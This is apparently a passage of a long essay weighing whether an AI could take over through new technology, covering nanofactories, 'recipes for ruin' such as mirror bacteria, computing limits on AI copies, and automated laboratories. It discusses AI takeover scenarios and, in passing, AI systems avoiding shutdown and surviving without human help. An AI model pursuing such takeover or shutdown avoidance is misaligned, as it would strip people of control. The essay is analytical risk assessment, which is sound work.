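Every bacterium is a self-replicating molecular machine, so physics allows such machines. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* explains that Drexler relied on this "existence proof" as well as on known physics and chemistry. But bacteria are soft and watery, and they build mainly with proteins. Their existence does not show that a dry, rigid machine could copy itself, or that any machine could outcompete them outdoors.

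The chemistry and engineering blogger bhauth argues that a microscopic replicator superior to living cells is unlikely. Its moving parts would need a liquid around them, because surfaces cling together strongly at that scale, and an internal vacuum would leak whenever the machine took in material. Water is by far the best liquid for this, but it corrodes bare metal. Controlled reactions also need flexible catalysts that change shape as they grab and release molecules. At ordinary temperatures these catalysts shake violently, so a rigid arm could not use them to place atoms exactly. A machine with water, enzymes and equipment for making more enzymes would be a living cell, and any robot arms on it would be redundant.

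This argument is strong against the germ-like machines of takeover stories but weaker against Drexler's factory, which could sit inside a large vacuum chamber with ordinary pumps and sensors. CBN's researchers already do chemistry in a vacuum without enzymes, using a large microscope to check whether each reaction has happened. Such a factory could still be dangerous, but it could not drift through the air or hide in someone's blood. The argument also tends to show that one solution to each problem causes another problem, which leaves open whether a designer could avoid both by changing several things at once.

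In a comment that bhauth quotes and answers in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, Yudkowsky argues that machines could outperform biology because evolution can only reach a design through small mutations that each bring an advantage, while an engineer can change many parts together. A wheel and a bearing are useless without each other, so evolution rarely produces either, and Yudkowsky knew of only three cases where it had produced a freely rotating wheel. He also argues that flesh is weak because forces like static cling hold its molecules together at the weakest joints. Diamond is strong because covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, lock its atoms into a regular crystal. He sees little reason to think that enzymes for making diamond are physically difficult, and suggests that evolution might not have produced them because it needed three lucky changes at once.

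bhauth replies that proteins seldom rotate because rotation is seldom useful to them, and that it has evolved where it helps. Cells use rotating motors to swim, make fuel and unwind DNA. Diamond is missing from animals for a chemical reason, which is that growing it takes highly reactive molecules that form only under extreme conditions, in containers far larger than a cell. Bones use calcium phosphate because its ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can carry them. A commenter objected that enzymes already join carbon atoms when they make fats. bhauth answered that attaching a fourth neighbour to a carbon atom is especially hard, and carbon atoms inside a diamond all have four. The commenter then agreed that enzymes would find it very difficult, while still seeing a few possible routes.

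The two also disagree about strength. Strong bonds do not guarantee a strong object, because large objects usually fail where cracks spread. bhauth cites tests in which thin diamond films had a tensile strength of only 230 to 410 megapascals, less than many steels. Spider silk, which evolution produced, can be stronger than steel. Another commenter defends Yudkowsky by arguing that nanotechnology could control a material's fine structure and so bring it close to its theoretical strength. That may be true, but it assumes that such precise manufacturing is feasible, which is the question at issue. A third commenter doubts that strength matters much, since nanobots could eat a forest from the ground without growing taller than the trees.

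Yudkowsky is less convincing than bhauth on whether enzymes could make diamond. His broader claim, that evolution has missed useful designs, is more plausible, since people make jet engines and computer chips and no organism does. But people make them in factories with furnaces, vacuum chambers and purified materials, which a microbe-sized machine would have to do without.

In a November 2023 comment on titotal's investigation, Yudkowsky said he had mostly switched to the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" made people worry about the lack of known ways to build diamond atom by atom. The new phrase covers many more materials, which makes his claim harder to refute. The broader claim also has less evidence behind it, because the detailed studies he used to rely on were mostly about stiff, diamond-like structures.

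### How much could AI help?

titotal expected machine learning to help only modestly over the following decade, assuming AI did not rapidly improve itself. It could speed up some simulations, sort microscope images and help position atoms. But the equations of quantum physics are too hard to solve exactly for large systems, and good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. People would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment had failed. titotal wrote this when ChatGPT's main contribution to the author's own research was help with code and paperwork, so the estimate of what software can do is out of date. The physical work has changed less.

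According to titotal, even an AI far more capable than people would move at human speed if it relied on human laboratories, and people would first have to build any fully automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. titotal thought people would have a very good chance of noticing and stopping the project. Open Philanthropy's interviewees similarly thought that sudden progress would be very unlikely to surprise a close observer, unless someone ran a secret Manhattan Project. However, titotal's literature search missed CBN, a company that had been at work for about 15 years, which suggests some caution about whether observers would notice.

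Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that titotal should have asked whether a million superintelligences, with an obedient nation to do physical work for them, could succeed within a few years. He put the chance at roughly 50%, which he called a wild guess. titotal doubted that so many AI systems would cooperate or that everyone in the nation would keep quiet.

Kokotajlo and titotal both see about a 95% or higher chance that some self-replicating technology more impressive than existing life is physically possible. For a nanofactory built from diamond-like material, Kokotajlo said 80% and titotal said between 0 and 10%. Their disagreement about takeover is therefore less about whether any self-replicating technology could surpass existing life than about how many experiments it would take to find one.

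AI has made a clearer difference to soft nanotechnology, which uses materials such as proteins. In 1981 Drexler proposed that scientists start by designing proteins to serve as the first crude molecular machines. Progress was slow for 40 years because proteins were hard to design. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler writes that this obstacle "has melted away" thanks to AI systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and newer systems that design them. He adds that the route from proteins to advanced factories is still long and requires several more generations of materials and devices. Richard Jones, a physicist whom Open Philanthropy interviewed, doubts that soft machines can build hard ones at all. titotal asks why a wobbly protein arm would place atoms better than a computer-controlled microscope.

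Drexler expects design to be the main bottleneck on this route and AI to set the pace, while titotal expects the bottleneck to be experiments. The CBN papers contain some evidence for each view, though they show little sign that AI sped up the work. When Cowie and colleagues' tool pulls away, either its bond to the carbon breaks or the carbon's bond to the silicon does. Calculations put the two bonds at almost the same strength, so only experiments could show that the carbon nearly always stays on the silicon. Blue and colleagues, by contrast, predicted that a stronger bond inside the tool would make it remove silicon instead of leaving carbon behind. They calculated that their redesign made the difference in strength between the two bonds about ten times larger, and the redesigned tool removed silicon every time.

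## How much powerful technology is left to discover?

Even if molecular nanotechnology is impossible, an AI might discover some other weapon or source of power that people have never considered. A technological pessimist therefore has to argue that very few such radical discoveries remain. The main argument for this starts from how much physicists already know.

### Do the known laws of physics set a low ceiling?

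In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were "completely known", and that the only difficulty was solving the equations. The Nobel-winning physicist Frank Wilczek writes in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that this claim "looks better than ever". He calls the current laws of physics the Core Theory. It covers gravity, electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces, and experimenters have tested it under far more extreme conditions than chemists, biologists or engineers need.

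*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that the ancient Greeks probably also thought they understood everyday physics, as did physicists after Newton. The physicist Sean Carroll, whose earlier book prompted the remark, addresses this objection in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). Newton's law of gravity does not indicate where it will fail. It fails where gravity is strong, which slightly alters Mercury's orbit, but before anyone measured this, it could equally have failed where gravity is weak. Modern theories of the type called effective field theories specify the range of energies in which they should hold, and the Core Theory's range includes everything in daily life.

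An unknown particle could upset everyday physics only if it interacted noticeably with ordinary matter, and Carroll argues that experimenters would already have found such a particle. By a principle called crossing symmetry, a particle that can bounce off an electron can also appear when an electron collides with a positron, and the stronger the interaction, the more often this happens. Any undiscovered particle must therefore be too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to affect everyday life, in which he includes technology. Carroll offers this as a good reason for confidence, not as a proof, because it assumes that quantum mechanics and relativity will keep working in conditions where they have always worked so far.

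In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), the physicist Adrian Kent thinks it plausible that physicists will find something beyond quantum theory, but doubts that it would bring new weapons. He has bet a colleague one case of wine against a hundred that physicists will have gone beyond the theory's standard account of measurement by 2040. He sees no plausible reason to expect something like cold fusion, and says the progress of subatomic physics since the 1930s gives no reason to expect other new ways of releasing energy. He thinks more powerful computers are a likelier result, though he gives new kinds of measurement only about a 1% chance of transforming computing in the medium term.

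In an appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders apply the same reasoning to superintelligence. An AI's inventions would have to obey the physical laws people already know, so they "may end up looking familiar rather than alien". For example, an AI would have to draw energy from the Sun, the Earth or the Moon, lose some of it in any engine that runs on heat, and move the rest around as fuel or electricity. People would probably have already considered any kind of power station it built, even one running on nuclear fusion. To design a fusion plant, the AI would start from known methods, run imperfect simulations and choose experiments to fill the gaps. This argument about physics does not depend on the paper's main forecast, which is about when AI will be able to do most human work cheaply.

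Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take their evidence from chess. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program that learned the game in less than a day without studying any human games, and then beat the best existing program. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts could follow most of its moves. It won by doing familiar things better, such as controlling the centre and protecting its king, rather than by finding a secret shortcut, and it still lost 24 of 1,200 games to the older program. They estimate that a human grandmaster would reliably beat AlphaZero if it started without its queen, though nobody had tested this.

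Chess is a poor model of invention, however. Its pieces never change, while engineers keep making new materials and machines and using them to make others. People had also studied chess intensively for centuries before AlphaZero, whereas large parts of chemistry and biology remain unexplored.

The known-physics argument has a more basic gap, which Dirac acknowledged in the second half of his remark: physicists know the equations but can solve them only for fairly simple cases. They can therefore rule out some inventions without knowing which others are possible. Carroll says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that he understands the higher levels of reality built on the Core Theory. Wilczek asks whether any material could support an elevator into space, or carry electricity without resistance at room temperature, and he expects faster computers to settle such questions. He also predicts that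 within a century, machines will reproduce themselves and will build other sophisticated machines from crude raw materials with little human supervision. All of this would use physics he considers known. Someone who agrees with Wilczek could accept the known-physics argument and still reject technological pessimism, except perhaps the slow-development version, since his forecasts run to 2115.

### Are researchers running out of ideas?

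Pessimists can also point to evidence from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the number of researchers in various industries with the progress they made. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each one contributes about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling everywhere they looked. In drug research, according to a summary by MIT Sloan, productivity measured by approved drugs fell by 3.5% a year.

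This is good evidence that discoveries take more research effort than they used to, but enough researchers can still make them. The growth rate equals the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Chips kept improving because the number of researchers rose about as fast as their productivity fell. AI systems might increase the number of researchers far more, although they would also need laboratories and time for experiments.

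Steady percentage growth is also a demanding standard for research productivity. Twenty doublings over 40 years multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about a million. The number of researchers grew only 18-fold, so each one was adding tens of thousands of times more transistors to a chip at the end of the period than at the beginning. Productivity fell only in the sense that each doubling took more work than the last.

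Finally, a trend within an industry is weak evidence about discoveries that start a new one. Somebody who tracked improvements in chemical explosives up to 1945 might have found steadily falling returns and no sign of the atomic bomb. The economists' own data include a milder example, cancer research, whose productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined. To them, this suggests that ideas in some fields get easier to find before they get harder. If an AI opened a new field, ideas there might also get easier to find at first.

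### Surprises in known nature

The physicist Michael Nielsen has argued the opposite case in several essays. *Which Future?* (2026) begins with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The excess was about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion, and the unexpected fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation.

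The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers thought only lithium-6 would add to the explosion, but the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuels nuclear fusion, much faster than they expected. Nielsen concludes that outstanding scientists had missed a deadly possibility "latent in nature".

Castle Bravo shows that experts can misjudge what a device will do even when they understand it well enough to build it. But it is weaker evidence that unknown kinds of weapon exist, because a familiar kind of weapon turned out to be two and a half times as powerful as predicted. Known physics also sometimes lets people rule out a catastrophe without risking it. Nielsen also describes how physicists in 1946 investigated whether a hydrogen bomb could set fire to the nitrogen in the air and end almost all life on Earth, and correctly concluded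 that it could not.

The atomic bomb was a surprise on a larger scale. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the bomb would never go off, adding "I speak as an expert in explosives". Leahy's doubt was understandable, because, as Nielsen remarks in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), it sounds absurd that two inert lumps of material, each light enough to carry, could destroy a city when pushed together fast enough. But Carroll can fairly reply that the bomb came from a part of physics that was still new, since physicists discovered the reaction behind it only a few years before they built it. To challenge the known-physics argument directly, Nielsen needs an example of a danger that stayed hidden long after the relevant laws were known.

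Nielsen imagines a planet where the air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and much of the sand consists of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark. Magnesium burns so hot that it can pull more oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so the fire spreads from grain to grain across the planet. Before that discovery, a warning about a world-destroying fire would have sounded ridiculous. The story shows that a planet could have such a weakness without any exotic physics, though Nielsen made only a few basic checks of the chemistry, and the story gives no reason to think that Earth has a similar one.

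Molecules can combine in so many ways that random events have tried only a tiny fraction of the combinations. A designer who understands the chemistry can go straight to the promising ones, and so can make things that four billion years of accidents have not, such as computer chips. This weakens an objection a sceptic might raise, that if Earth were so easy to ruin, some accident would already have done it. Nielsen grants that the objection has some force against dangers that chance could easily trigger.

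### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nielsen's examples support the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in a 2019 paper. According to this hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity governs itself far more tightly than it does now. Bostrom describes the present world as semi-anarchic for three reasons. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes. Countries have no dependable way to solve global problems when their vital interests conflict. Human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

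Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Developing them cost the United States more than $20 billion in 2023 money, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would be so difficult. Nielsen calculates that a one-kilotonne explosion releases about 4 trillion joules, roughly $50,000 worth of electricity, so energy is not the obstacle. Small groups can't build a bomb mainly because the nuclear material is hard to produce and governments guard it. If there were a cheap way to produce the material, people would have very little protection left.

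Nielsen uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a simple, cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity. He has become more worried about such recipes. In 2023 he called the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question and thought only that nobody should be confident it was false. By 2026 he considered it "very likely" that superintelligent AI would find recipes for ruin, though he knew of none so far. The opposite view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if governments stay as weak as they are.

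Nielsen regards these views as two ends of a scale, with the world moving along it as technology and institutions change. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, though doing so would have taken a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks that by 2026 biological engineering had plausibly made much smaller groups capable of world-changing destruction.

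Technological pessimism is a stronger claim than the Friendly World Hypothesis. Bostrom and Nielsen worry mostly about dangers that many people could unleash, so they care a lot whether a technology is cheap. An AI that controlled a large company or a government could afford an expensive weapon. Even if the world were safe from amateurs, there could still be a discovery that would let an AI take over.

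Conversely, a recipe for ruin might be useless to an AI that wants to rule people or still needs their labour, because it only destroys. Nielsen treats AI takeover as a special case of the vulnerable world hypothesis and thinks it makes little difference whether a human or an AI holds the destructive power. That is reasonable if the question is whether humanity is in danger, but the distinction matters a good deal if the question is whether an AI could take over.

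### Mirror bacteria

One of Nielsen's candidates for a recipe for ruin, mirror bacteria, needs no new physics. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and life almost always uses only one of them. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would be a copy of an ordinary bacterium with every molecule reversed. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise it, so it could spread unchecked and drive many species to extinction.

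Researchers were working on some basic elements of mirror life out of curiosity until recently, when many of them published a joint warning in *Science* and publicly abandoned the work. Their prediction about immune systems and ecosystems is untested, and releasing the organism to test it would be too dangerous.

The example partly supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, since people thought of mirror bacteria without help from a superintelligence. But it also shows that a familiar invention can still be catastrophic. A physicist could not have found this danger from the laws of physics alone, because it depends on which molecules life happens to use and what immune systems have evolved to recognise, and both are partly accidents of history.

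Mirror bacteria are among the engineered organisms that are hard to classify under technological pessimism. Specialists would have to judge whether making them would take too much new biology to count as ordinary engineering. Either way, they would be a strange tool for an AI that meant to govern, because the AI could not withdraw the threat once the bacteria were spreading unchecked.

The scientists' decision to stop is encouraging because it shows that researchers can sometimes foresee a danger and give up interesting work to avoid it. But their decision would not restrain an AI that had its own laboratory and different aims.

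### A ceiling on weapons is not a ceiling on AI

Even if the pessimist is right that no terrible weapons are left to discover, AI systems could still gain a great deal of power by being numerous, as in Karnofsky's scenario of human-level systems that work together. Computing has a physical limit, and it is one of the few technologies whose limit we can roughly calculate.

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must use a minimum amount of energy. At room temperature, one joule is enough to erase at most about 3×10²⁰ bits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, turn this into a limit on arithmetic. An operation such as adding or multiplying takes in two numbers and produces one, so a chip that uses 8-bit numbers discards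 at least 8 bits each time. They round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps:

3×10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation = 3×10¹⁹ operations per joule

Chips in early 2025 managed about 10¹³. The limit is about 3 million times higher, or about 6.5 powers of ten. Present kinds of chip could probably improve by only about 200 times. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who are much more doubtful about fast progress, likewise expect chips to improve by at most about 100 times within 15 years. However, Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. If engineers could build reversible computers, which avoid erasing it, the ceiling would be higher.

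The number of AI copies that can run at once is roughly the power supply multiplied by the operations per joule, divided by the operations per second that each copy needs. Nobody knows the last figure. Davidson and colleagues assume that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 10¹⁵ a second over 30 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10²⁰ or more operations a second. The table uses both per-second figures for a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and ignores cooling and other overheads.

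| Chips | Operations per joule | Copies, if each needs 10¹⁵ operations a second | Copies, if each needs 10²⁰ operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 10¹³ | 10 million | 100 |
| Best chips of the present kind | 2×10¹⁵ | 2 billion | 20,000 |
| Limit for conventional computing | 3×10¹⁹ | 30 trillion | 300 million |

The two columns differ by a factor of 100,000, so no single number in the table is reliable, but comparing the rows is more informative. Moving from the first row to the second requires only better versions of known chips, which the ordinary-engineering version of technological pessimism allows. Reaching the third row would probably require a new kind of chip, which a strict pessimist could rule out.

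AI computing has room to grow even with existing technology, provided factories can keep making chips of the present design. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips used only 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity when they wrote, and that this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. They also think better software could bring a gain of about 13 powers of ten. That figure is much less certain than the physical limit, because it rests on a comparison between human learning and a guess about a future AI model, plus a further guess about how far learning could improve on the brain's. They describe the whole note as rough.

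A large population of AI systems would not necessarily be powerful. A billion copies with no robots, money or human helpers could do little except think and send messages. But while a pessimist may argue that the known laws of physics rule out new weapons, those laws don't limit the number of AI systems to anything near its present level.

### What evidence could change someone's mind?

Nielsen believes that people's intuitions about how much is left to discover depend heavily on their field. Physicists, chemists and biologists who know the history of their subjects have seen simple rules lead to astonishing results, from fire to nuclear chain reactions, and they learn to expect more. Economists have different experience and may look for different things. The evidence fits this pattern to some extent, since economists measured the falling returns to research and a physicist collected the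 examples of surprising discoveries. But Carroll and Kent are also physicists, and they provide some of the best arguments for pessimism. Nielsen adds that many of the firmest believers in danger from superintelligence have no relevant scientific training and take their intuitions from science fiction, where people can easily mistake a plausible story for a true one.

Nielsen compares the dispute to early arguments about climate change. At the start of the twentieth century, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and most experts agreed by the 1990s. Nielsen thinks the debate about superintelligence is still at the "toy model" stage. It may stay there longer than the climate debate did, because climate scientists could check their models against the atmosphere,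 while nobody can measure inventions that do not yet exist.

Nielsen accepts that the vulnerable world hypothesis can't be tested in the usual way, because it covers every technology anyone might ever invent. Finding a single recipe for ruin would refute the friendly view, but no number of failed searches could prove it. Still, evidence can make either view more or less plausible.

Estimating how often a suspected catastrophe turns out to be real would require counting the false alarms as well as the surprises. Nielsen's list of things that people failed to foresee includes fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics. A list of false alarms would include the burning atmosphere that physicists ruled out in 1946 and "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that some people feared a particle collider might create, setting off a runaway reaction. Kent found serious flaws in the official reassurances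 about strangelets, but the colliders have since run for years without harm.

The record of AI in science should become more informative as AI systems do more of the research. If they search chemistry and biology for years and mostly find better versions of familiar things, the pessimist's case will get stronger. A series of results that astonished specialists would weaken it, even if all were harmless. A room-temperature superconductor, for example, would show that very large effects can remain undiscovered even when the underlying laws are well known.

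Direct evidence about weapons will be harder to get, because people who find it have good reasons to keep quiet. Nielsen removed a section on particular viruses from the published version of his 2026 talk, although all the facts in it were already public. He complains that critics call such warnings vague if they leave out the details and irresponsible if they include them. He also urges scientists to resist the temptation to prove that a recipe for ruin exists. If scientists follow this advice, the published evidence will make the world look somewhat safer than it is, and pessimists should allow for that. But pessimists don't have to take secret evidence on trust, since people who have no evidence could also claim to be withholding it.

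## How fast could AI turn ideas into working technology?

An AI that designed a powerful new weapon would still have to test, build and use it. If these steps take years or decades, as the slow-development version of technological pessimism holds, people would have time to notice the work and perhaps stop it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Ajeya Cotra said that people's views on AI risk depend strongly on how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology.

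Experiments can cause delays because they take physical time, and they are necessary when systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Building factories and instruments also takes time, as does getting people to adopt the resulting technology.

### Waiting for experiments

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they contrast the chess program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data, which improved performance again. AlphaZero did this in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because their mistakes can kill people, which meant developers could expand road tests only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor think much valuable knowledge is similarly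 slow to acquire. Organisations don't write down a lot of what they know, and learning anything new about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, and societies will limit how fast those can proceed.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts many of the same obstacles but expects much faster progress. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would still hold them back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems that are inherently hard to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of clever theories but lack the data to choose between them. He guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10 years.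 He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

Amodei bases this guess on the history of biology. He thinks more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and they could often have made them sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Cleverer scientists might have realised this earlier.

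Hindsight makes the CRISPR example look stronger than it is. Biologists in the 1980s knew thousands of odd facts about bacteria, most of which never led to a tool. An AI at the time would have had to pick out the useful one or spend a long time testing many of them. Still, an AI that could narrow thousands of candidates to a few dozen would have saved years.

### When prediction fails

An AI could skip an experiment if it could predict the result. This is very hard in a chaotic system, because small measurement errors keep multiplying. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, since 20 doublings multiply an error by roughly a million. Amodei gives the example of three bodies orbiting under each other's gravity. He expects that even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict their paths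 only slightly further ahead than people can now.

Even with perfect measurements, an AI could not always predict an outcome by reasoning alone. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out how it ends is to work through every step. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse centuries ahead without following the Moon through each orbit, but an irreducible process allows no such shortcut, however intelligent the forecaster is. If a new microbe or nanomachine behaves like this, an AI has to run a simulation or an experiment to find out whether a design works.

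Irreducibility rules out skipping steps, but it doesn't limit how fast a computer can carry them out. A good traffic simulation can cover a day in seconds. But molecules often react far faster than a supercomputer can simulate them, so for many chemical questions an experiment is quicker.

Designers also rarely need to know everything about a system. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how every atom moves as it folds, and Amodei notes that it did much better than decades of careful physics modelling. This reduces the need for new experiments, but AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. A machine unlike anything in the data would be harder to predict. Designers can reduce this problem by choosing things that behave predictably, as aircraft engineers do when they shape a wing to fly steadily even though they can't forecast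 every swirl of air.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan says that truly convincing simulations would be strong evidence against his view that the outside world limits AI's progress, as would AI systems that learned from games and then did well at messier tasks. For Cotra, the tasks that matter most are making money, surviving without human help and avoiding shutdown, none of which requires a new theory of chemistry.

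### What faster thinking buys

A ten-year project might consist of five years of thinking and five years of physical work, such as growing cells or building equipment, with no overlap between the two. If AI made the thinking 100 times faster, it would take about 18 days. The physical work would still take five years, so the whole project would be only about twice as fast.

The general rule, known to computer scientists as Amdahl's law, is:

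speed-up = 1 ÷ (*p*/*r* + (1 − *p*)/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on physical work, *r* is how many times faster that work becomes, and *s* is how many times faster the thinking becomes.

| What AI does | Thinking | Physical work | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Thinks 100 times faster | 0.05 years | 5 years | 5.05 years | 2.0 |
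| Thinks 1,000 times faster | 0.005 years | 5 years | 5.005 years | 2.0 |
| Thinks 100 times faster and halves the physical work | 0.05 years | 2.5 years | 2.55 years | 3.9 |
| Thinks 100 times faster and cuts the physical work to a tenth | 0.05 years | 0.5 years | 0.55 years | 18 |

Speeding up thinking from 100 to 1,000 times human speed saves about 16 days, while halving the physical work saves two and a half years. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that an AI does not remove the bottlenecks outside it by improving its own design. A superintelligence that thought a million times faster than people would still take five years to finish this project if it needed all the same experiments.

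But a superintelligence might not need all the same experiments. The time they take is roughly the number of rounds that must be done one after another, multiplied by the length of a round. An AI can reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments or by running many at once. To reach Amodei's tenfold speed-up, AI would have to cut the physical work in the example from five years to about eleven months, making it more than five times faster. He expects much of this to come from working on many discoveries in parallel, and thinks new methods could eventually replace some slow steps, such as tests on live animals. A commentator quoted on the LessWrong page *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks even Amodei is too cautious, and doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks he describes.

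These numbers matter a lot to the nanotechnology debate. A twofold speed-up would cut titotal's minimum of 60 years for nanofactories to 30, and a tenfold speed-up to six. Six years would still fit the slow-development version but would be much less reassuring than 60. The half-and-half split is also invented. A field with no physical work would speed up by the full factor of 100, but one that is 95% physical work could not even double its speed without faster experiments.

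### Laboratories run by AI

By 2026, several groups had let AI systems choose experiments and robots do much of the lab work. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, bakes powders into new battery materials. It works through the night and goes from one experiment to the next about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. If all physical work could speed up that much, the slow-development version of technological pessimism would mostly fail.

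The A-Lab's speed still depends on human help, however. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots often cannot recover, so a graduate student gets a message and tries to fix the problem from bed. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could switch it on. In 2023 the lab's researchers announced in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. They later corrected the paper after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. People still have to check the results, which also limits the overall speed. If checking takes 5% of a project's time and gets no faster, the whole project can speed up at most 20 times.

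OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested a larger system, in which they connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and gave it the task of making proteins more cheaply without using living cells. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments over six months, or about 200 a day, with minimal human intervention. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer of cell-free protein synthesis* reports that the system cut the cost per gram by 40% compared with the best previous method and raised the yield by 27%. The result is useful, but it improves a known process, which the ordinary-engineering version of the premise allows.

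A yeast laboratory built by Swedish and British scientists shows how much parallel work can help. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the laboratory's system used nearly 60,000 facts about yeast to make 1,933 predictions about how 16 amino acids would affect the yeast's resistance to various chemicals. Robots then grew cultures for about 20 hours per experiment. Testing the predictions one at a time would take more than four years, but a laboratory with enough equipment could test them all in a day. An experiment that depended on the previous day's result would still have to wait for it, however much equipment the laboratory had.

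The yeast experiments also show why prediction alone isn't enough. The system correctly predicted that the amino acid arginine would strengthen caffeine's effect on yeast. It also predicted that another amino acid, lysine, would make yeast more vulnerable to high concentrations of sugar, but lysine protected the cells. The scientists still prepared solutions, carried some of the plates between machines and checked the experimental plans for safety.

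In August 2026 Google researchers reported the best evidence so far that AI can reduce the number of experiments. *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, explains that they gave Google's AI model Gemini a description of a home-built furnace for growing crystals a single layer thick. Published recipes often fail on a different furnace, and researchers can spend weeks or months adjusting the settings. Gemini produced machine instructions within minutes, and three semiconductor materials grew successfully on the first attempt, including two the team had never grown on that furnace. Narayanan and Kapoor expect unwritten knowledge about particular equipment to slow AI down, so this result counts somewhat against their view.

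A less familiar material took the same team much longer. Google's system proposed 272 ways of making it without the usual dangerous chemicals, and the researchers needed 25 rounds of experiments to get something that looked right. At first they could repeat that result only 11.5% of the time. The main cause of the failures was a leak that let oxygen into the furnace. The success rate rose to 68% after they cleaned the tube, replaced the seals and improved their maintenance, but they still could not be sure that they had made the intended material. An AI working on an unfamiliar weapon would run into similar faults and would need a person or a robot to fix them.

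The researchers also tried replacing experiments with predictions. They showed the system pictures of engineered bacteria grown at several concentrations of a chemical and asked it what the colonies would look like at concentrations in between. On three of four measures of shape, the predictions did not differ significantly from the real colonies, though the predicted colonies were too round. Filling in gaps like this could make many routine experiments unnecessary, but it is much easier than predicting how a new kind of organism will behave.

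### Proofs, drugs and original ideas

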